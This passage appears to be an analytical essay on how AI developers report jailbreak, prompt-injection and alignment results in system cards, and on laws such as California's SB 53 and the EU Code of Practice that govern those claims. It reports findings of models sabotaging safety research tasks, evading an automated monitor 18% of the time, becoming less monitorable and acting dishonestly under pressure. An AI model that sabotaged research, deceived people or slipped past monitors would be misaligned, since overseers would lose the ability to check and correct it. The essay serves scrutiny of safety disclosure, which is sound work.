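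SpaceXAI's own tests also show changes in opposite directions. Compliance on its standard jailbreaks fell to about one-eighteenth of Grok 4.5's rate, but compliance on another set, StrongREJECT, rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. SpaceXAI deserves credit for publishing both results, though it doesn't explain the difference.

Adding a jailbreak to a test can lower the rate at which a model complies with harmful requests. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the version that reasons before answering complied with 7% of plain harmful requests, but only 2% when the tester added a jailbreak. The model had probably learned to recognise that jailbreak as a warning sign, so the 2% is weak evidence of how it would respond to an unfamiliar one.

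All three companies mostly compare a model with its predecessor, which FAR.AI criticises because it shows improvement but not whether the model is secure. SpaceXAI makes one exception with HackerBench, its cybersecurity test, on which Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of harmful and dual-use requests, compared with 22.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 35.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison is more useful than most of the other figures because each model had its maker's standard safeguards on. However, SpaceXAI wrote the test and decided which requests a model should refuse, so rivals that deliberately allow some dual-use work will do badly even if their safeguards work as intended.

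Press coverage can omit who built a benchmark. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reported the company's claim that its September model had set a record on HackerBench, but did not mention that the company had built the benchmark.

False positives depend just as much on what the company wants to allow. In a post about biology, SpaceXAI rates the risk of refusing routine work "as equally serious as the risk of aiding malicious use". Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. False positives also vary by type of task. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) reports that Anthropic's classifiers had been triggering on 42% of a coding benchmark, falling to 5% with Opus 5, while GPT-5.6 Sol's never triggered. A customer who mainly writes software would learn more from those numbers than from a refusal rate on harmless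 questions chosen by the company.

The version of a card also matters, because developers sometimes revise cards after publication. SpaceXAI corrected its HackerBench, self-harm and honesty results five days after publishing them. Anthropic revised the Fable 5 card two days after release, partly because it had mislabelled several Fable charts as "Mythos". Only the labels were wrong, but the error mattered because the two products have different safeguards.

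### Where the two kinds of result appear

SpaceXAI reports typical-case and worst-case results in neighbouring sections of one short card and leaves the reader to weigh them. OpenAI's system card also separates them, but OpenAI's shorter summary of the Astra release combines them. There, OpenAI writes that Astra responds more safely to "challenging requests drawn from production and adversarial human red-teaming" ("production" means real use). This sentence doesn't show whether the model improved on ordinary users' requests, attackers' requests or both. The distinction matters because in cybersecurity Astra became much harder to jailbreak while its score on requests from real chats fell slightly.

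Google DeepMind publishes the full results of its evaluations in safety reports and summarises them in model cards, according to its *Frontier Safety*. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) is meant to give only "essential information". This suits customers who want a short document, but the summary can leave out most of what they need to judge an attack. VentureBeat found that, in the Gemini 3 model card, Google called the model its "most secure model yet" and reported better resistance to prompt injection than in earlier models, but gave no absolute attack success rates or results for repeated attempts.

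Google DeepMind is more open about uncertainty in its separate report on severe risks, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*. The company describes estimating the harm that could follow if the model helped an attacker, much as the example safety case does. It calls these estimates "highly uncertain" and uses them to decide which scenarios deserve attention first. This is a sensible use of rough numbers, and it requires less precision than a release threshold would. The company's thresholds are levels of capability at which, according to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model without further protections could pose severe risk.

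Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) links result to decision most directly. Meta found that the model reached its "high risk" threshold before protections, though not for loss of control. It concluded that its safeguards had reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower" in every area, "and we therefore release Muse Spark 1.1". The weak point is the step from "high" to "moderate", because these labels don't show how much attack the safeguards had to withstand.

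### Declines that did not stop a release

Meta's earlier *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* also shows why a worse typical-case result rarely affects a release. It presents the catastrophic-risk tests together with the evidence behind the launch decision, and covers everyday content safety separately, as outside the framework. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks are also about catastrophic or severe harm, so a model could get somewhat worse at handling ordinary harmful requests without coming closer to a threshold.

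Anthropic released Fable 5 although it handled plainly harmful requests slightly less safely than Opus 4.8. The drop of 0.52 percentage points would mean 5,200 more unsafe responses per million such requests. Grok 4.6 also got worse on some measures. Its failure rate on self-harm conversations rose from 0.50% to 0.84%, and its dishonesty rate under pressure rose from 0.67% to 1.90%.

None of these declines was an obvious reason to withhold a model. They are small, some may be due to chance, and companies can often fix such problems after release. A company could also reasonably accept a slightly worse average in return for much stronger protection against hacking. But the release rules don't specify how large a decline would be too large. If several releases in a row each lost half a point, no rule would require anyone to notice the total decline.

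### xAI's limit of 1 in 20

xAI once had a rule that did set a number. In its framework of 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) made it a condition of deployment that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries". These came from an internal set of harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry, which xAI had developed with SecureBio.

The rule was better than a phrase such as "sufficiently minimize" because it fixed the limit before the test. Someone who saw a result of 8% would know that the model had failed, whatever the company's managers thought. But the rule specified almost nothing else about the test.

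The most important gap was that xAI didn't specify whether the answer rate was measured with or without jailbreaks. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed this out about an earlier version of the framework, which had the same limit. If the rate was measured without jailbreaks, the rule limited only a typical-case result. A model could then pass by answering 0% of plain restricted questions, even if it answered 100% of them with the right jailbreak.

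The number of attempts was also missing. If the model answers 4% of the time, which is within the limit, someone who tries 20 independent wordings has a 56% chance of getting at least one answer.

Sample size would also affect how much a pass meant. A model that answered four of 100 restricted questions would pass with a rate of 4%. But a model with a true rate of 8.9% would answer four or fewer about 5% of the time, so the result couldn't rule out a rate well above the 5% limit. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate was below 5% would take at least 59 randomly chosen questions, even if the model refused them all.

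The rule also applied only to biology and chemistry, so Grok 4.1's 7% answer rate on general harmful requests didn't break it, despite being above 1 in 20. In April 2026, while the December framework was in effect, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reported a 30% violation rate on AgentHarm, a test of harmful tasks for agents, and a 33% success rate for prompt injections. Neither result counted towards the limit. The Grok 4.6 card has no prompt-injection result.

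Outsiders couldn't easily check compliance either. The LessWrong copy of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* added that xAI had not stated whether it met its own limit. The framework's other numerical rule was too loose to matter much. It allowed a dishonesty rate of up to 1 in 2 on a standard honesty test, so a model could become much less honest and still comply.

The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June no longer includes the 1-in-20 rule or any other numerical limit. It allows a release only if the company judges the risks "acceptable" after considering risk tiers, safety margins and all the available evidence. The new framework is better in some ways, because it covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation in more depth and calls for expert red teaming to back up the test results. But it is much harder for an outsider to tell whether the company has followed it.

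Six weeks later, SpaceXAI wrote that Grok 4.6 scored below the framework's "safety thresholds" for dual-use knowledge. The model scored 67.4% on one of the tests, which covers practical virology. Neither document gives the threshold, so readers can't tell how far below it the model scored.

The Grok 4.6 results also show how much the old rule depended on the choice of questions. The model refused 100% of the dangerous requests in SpaceXAI's biology and chemistry sets, which would have clearly passed. It refused 90.7% of another set, which contained the most sensitive dual-use biology questions. If xAI had counted those as restricted, the 9.3% answer rate would have clearly failed. There are good reasons not to count them, since the questions aren't malicious and the model was tested without its production safeguards. A useful numerical rule would specify in advance which questions count and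 which safeguards are on during testing.

Few companies have come this close to setting a measurable limit. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the updated frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI "have weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds and truly independent audits.

### The CAISS analysis of the Fable 5 card

The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS), part of the Norwegian research organisation Simula, examined how well a system card's summary matches its contents. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers looked at whether outsiders could verify the results and whether Anthropic had presented them fairly, but did not test the models.

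They mainly criticized Anthropic for reporting several declines "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. CAISS also found that the model and its safeguards had become worse at blocking prompt injections, and that the model handled self-harm risks less well.

Anthropic gave a more reassuring summary in its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, where it described the level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. This doesn't contradict AISI's result, because Anthropic was describing an overall score from its own automated assessment, and an overall score can hide a large change in one behaviour. If the score were the average of 50 behaviours, for example, a rise in one of them from 2% to 14% would raise the average by only 0.24 percentage points.

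The change also seems to have been large in absolute terms. Mowshowitz quotes figures of 13.6% for Mythos and 0.1% for Opus 5 on compromising safety research. If the 13.6% comes from the test that CAISS cites, the older models were at about 2%. The Opus 5 figure suggests the problem didn't carry over to the next release.

The CAISS summary was right to include a decline on prompt injection, but the evidence is more mixed than it suggests. Mythos 5 did much worse than Mythos Preview on the browser test until Anthropic updated the safeguards. It did slightly better on the older Agent Red Teaming benchmark.

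CAISS also objected to a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling the user. SpaceXAI, by contrast, now advertises that it will never "silently downgrade intelligence" or switch to another model. Hidden safeguards may be harder for attackers to study, but customers and outside testers also have more trouble knowing what they are measuring.

The researchers did not treat these problems as mainly Anthropic's. They found similar declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5, and many of the strongest results in the Anthropic card depended on private test methods or large computing budgets, which is common across the industry. They also judged that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about how its models compare with competitors' and about test questions leaking into training data.

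Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examined whether readers of documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta can trace the company's reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. When they can't, Samadi argues, even a candid and detailed document gives them only a summary of the company's judgement. By this standard, Meta states its conclusion clearly ("we therefore release"), while SpaceXAI's card contains many measurements but no conclusion.

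The same problem affects claims about a model's character. Anthropic presented Opus 5 as its most aligned model yet. Mowshowitz objected that the evidence showed only that the model scored highest on automated alignment tests. He accepted that the scores had improved and that, for practical purposes, the model was better at the things Anthropic had checked.

### The penalty for publishing more

CAISS could criticise Anthropic's declines because Anthropic had published them. This gives companies an incentive to avoid running such tests, or to keep bad results private, so that critics and journalists have nothing to quote.

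In its article on Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat praised Anthropic for publishing prompt-injection results by number of attempts and with safeguards on and off. It included a table in which most of the equivalent entries for OpenAI and Google were "Not published". But the alarming numbers in the article's opening paragraph were all Anthropic's. VentureBeat later wrote that persistent attackers breach the defences more than half the time, which was true of the screen-operating test but not of the coding test.

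The article also reported Anthropic's published finding that Opus 4.6 could complete suspicious tasks without alerting an automated monitor 18% of the time. Anthropic had used the same figure to argue that a model with hidden goals would be "overwhelmingly likely to be caught". Both readings have some basis. An 18% success rate is worrying for a single act of sabotage, but if attempts were independent, a model would succeed unnoticed five times in a row only about once in 5,000 (0.18^5).

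Quoting an attack success rate without safeguards can be especially misleading when the rate with safeguards is left out. In the browser test, attackers succeeded in 81 of 129 scenarios against Opus 4.8 without safeguards, but in only 5 with the safeguards then in use. An article that quoted only the first number would be accurate, but it would overstate the exposure of customers with those safeguards by a factor of 16. Publishing only the second number would have prevented that mistake, but developers who use the model without safeguards would not have had the figure that applies to them.

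OpenAI had a similar experience with Astra after it disclosed the model's reduced monitorability in its public summary. *GPT-6 Astra* (Gonzales, 2026) described the safety disclosures as more consequential than the advertised improvements, and its headline called the model "so controversial". The coverage was fair because the decline was important, but a company that saw it might well decide to put the next such result deep in the system card instead of in the summary.

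Companies also get bad press for publishing no system card. Fortune (2025) reported on the missing model card for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a week after a spokesperson had called the card "forthcoming". *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) was entirely about the absence of a system card. A company can end this kind of coverage by publishing almost any card, but a detailed one gives reporters new material with every release. Companies are therefore probably under pressure to publish a card with few uncomfortable numbers.

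Outside testing weakens this incentive, because a company can't keep a result private if someone else can measure it. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 didn't show how attack success grew with repeated attempts. According to VentureBeat, the testing firm Promptfoo then found that jailbreak success rose from 4.3% at baseline to 78.5% in multi-turn conversations. A company's score on FAR.AI's leaderboard also doesn't depend on how much the company discloses. VentureBeat advises customers to ask every supplier for results on repeated attacks and to treat missing figures as a risk. If enough large customers did so, leaving a result out could hurt a company more than publishing a bad one.

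## What the law requires of a published safety statement

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws on how the largest AI developers manage and report severe risks. These laws mostly require a company to write its own safety rules, follow them and report on them. The three state laws also ban misleading claims. None of the four laws sets a maximum attack success rate or a minimum number of hours for red teaming.

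### California's SB 53

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it covers *frontier developers*, meaning anyone who has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and reviews all of this before a release. It must also comply with the framework, so its voluntary promises become enforceable. It can change the framework, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

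A company covered by the law must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, and a system card can serve as one. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law doesn't require the summary to include the number of attack attempts, the attacker's skill or the safeguards in use. Companies can redact details to protect trade secrets or public safety, among other reasons.

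No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they comply with their own frameworks. The ban isn't limited to formal reports, so it could apply to a launch post or an interview.

The ban exempts a statement only if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low, having missed that its classifiers were off on its contractor platforms. If a regulator challenged a rating like that, the company could probably show good faith, and the dispute would be over whether it was reasonable not to have checked.

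The definition of *catastrophic risk* narrows the ban considerably. The risk must be that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight
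- evade the control of its developer or user.

A person who jailbreaks a model and directs it through a cyberattack step by step may therefore fall outside the definition. Much of the published jailbreak testing of Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra was about misuse by human hackers, so the ban may not cover some of the best-known claims about those models.

The definition also excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model, such as a textbook. A company can't use a rival's chatbot to claim this exclusion. This is stricter than the marginal-risk argument OpenAI made for gpt-oss, which compared the model with other open models.

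Only the Attorney General can sue, only large developers face penalties, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. For a company that barely meets the revenue test, that is 0.2% of annual revenue. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception before passing the bill. An earlier California State Assembly analysis describes a draft that required annual outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them.

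### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, such as large-scale cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, one-tenth of California's threshold. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026).

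The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon as signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not listed. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show their compliance in some other way.

The *Safety & Security Chapter*, available from the Future of Life Institute, requires a signatory to explain in its framework how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For the main risks, the signatory must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. It must finalise the framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. This deadline makes it harder to fit the criteria to the results, although many of the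 results may already be in by then.

The company must also apply a *safety margin* to allow for later improvements in the model, tests that underestimated it and safeguards that attackers get around. (Anthropic uses the same term differently, for the extra requests its classifiers block.) Suppose a company would accept a model whose safeguards withstand experts for 40 hours, and its red team breaks them after 45. The model passes without a margin, but fails if the company raises the requirement by 50%, to 60 hours, to allow for better attackers. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

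Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", including jailbreaks and attempts to retrain the model. The company must test them more thoroughly the more a release depends on them. Its testers must also be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. AISI tested Fable 5's safeguards for two or three days before release, which is brief by that standard, although other teams tested them too.

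The company then explains its decision to the AI Office in a Model Report, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The report must justify why the risks are acceptable, describe the safety margin and list foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. Five samples are too few to reveal most judging errors. A judge that is wrong 5% of the time will get all five right about 77% of the time (0.95^5).

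A company that follows the Code could give the Office a careful argument and the public a much vaguer one. Signatories have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the chapter has no equivalent of California's ban on misleading statements.

The possible penalties are much larger than California's. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million. The Commission can also require a provider to reduce a risk, or ask it to restrict or recall a model. It prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers if those aren't enough.

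### New York and Illinois

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers rewrote it in 2026, and it now has the same ban on misleading statements as SB 53, with the same good-faith exception. Companies must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and private citizens can't sue under the Act. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to make further rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Those rules could require more detail about how companies test their safeguards.

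Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it the first state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers. The annual audits start in 2028. The Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to unredacted documents and bars them from having a financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The audit covers the whole section containing the ban on misleading statements, so an auditor would have good reason to compare a company's public claims with its internal results. The auditor checks whether the company followed the rules, including its own framework, but does not assess whether that framework is strict enough.

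### Three sentences under California's rule

The following examples are hypothetical and are not legal advice. In each, a large developer makes a statement about a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, so the statement concerns catastrophic risk.

**"The model is safe"** would be misleading if the company's own assessment had found a serious remaining risk, or if its testers had a jailbreak for weapons requests that nobody had fixed. It is the broadest of the three claims but may be the hardest to prove false, because the company could argue that "safe" only meant safe enough by its own standards. The ban wouldn't apply if the company was clearly talking about something else, such as how the model treats teenagers.

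The statement "Testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours" could be true and still mislead. The testers might have attacked a different model or a stricter version of the safeguards, or another team might have found a universal jailbreak in ten hours. The statement could also become misleading if the company kept repeating it after somebody reported a jailbreak. The rule might also cover omissions. For example, Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 didn't say that participants in the public bounty had attacked Opus 4.8. That omission isn't necessarily a violation, because the system card disclosed this and the bounty was about hacking, which may be outside the definition.

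**"Attacks succeed 2% of the time."** Suppose a company runs 1,000 attacks and 20 succeed, an overall rate of 2%. If 50 of the attacks sought weapons information and all 20 successes were among them, the success rate for weapons attacks is 40%. Quoting only the 2% in a discussion of weapons would be seriously misleading. The figure could also mislead if the company knew that repeated attempts or adaptive attackers succeeded much more often.

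In all three cases, the company's internal records would matter as much as the published claim. An outsider who reads only the claim usually can't tell what the company left out.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, an AI watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by not following its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The allegation wasn't about a jailbreak figure. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project said this rating required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

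OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that its tests and experts had found no such ability. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the system card. It acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

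The critics had some reason for doubt. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) promotes the model's ability to take on "long-running tasks". This ability isn't necessarily long-range autonomy, because a user can steer the model while it works. If the framework was unclear, OpenAI could have revised it and published its reasons, as SB 53 allows, instead of explaining its interpretation in the model's system card. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode also disputed that the wording was ambiguous.

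California's Attorney General's office told Nolan it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. Complaints in Europe may be just as hard to follow from outside. The European Commission announced online tools for complaints and whistleblowers in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), and the AI Office will keep what it receives confidential. The US order that took Fable 5 offline in June relied on export controls, not a law about safety claims.

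### Precise claims or fewer claims?

A company that could be penalized for a misleading statement might choose its words more carefully, or it might say less. Commenters on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* expect companies to say less. They argue that the ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, and that saying nothing in interviews and posts is probably safest.

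Two events in 2026 fit this view. OpenAI could defend itself partly by calling its own framework ambiguous, which would have been harder with a precise rule. In June, xAI removed its limit of answering 1 in 20 restricted queries, six months after SB 53 made it possible to penalise a company for breaking its own framework. xAI may well have had other reasons, but keeping a numerical limit had become riskier.

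However, companies can't respond to SB 53 by saying nothing, because it requires them to publish the results of their risk assessments. After the law took effect, Anthropic and OpenAI continued to publish unflattering details, such as AISI's early jailbreak of Fable 5 and the decline in how well a monitor could read Astra's reasoning. Both companies had done so before the law, so this shows only that the ban didn't stop them. Their support for the Illinois bill, reported by the Daily Herald, suggests that they could accept outside checks on their claims.

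The law's most likely effect is that companies keep publishing the reports it requires but become vaguer wherever they have a choice. A precise claim is easier to disprove, but also easier to defend as reasonable if the company states which model the testers attacked, for how long and with which safeguards on. California could strengthen the incentive for precision by requiring those details in every transparency report, since a company would then gain little by omitting them from its other statements.
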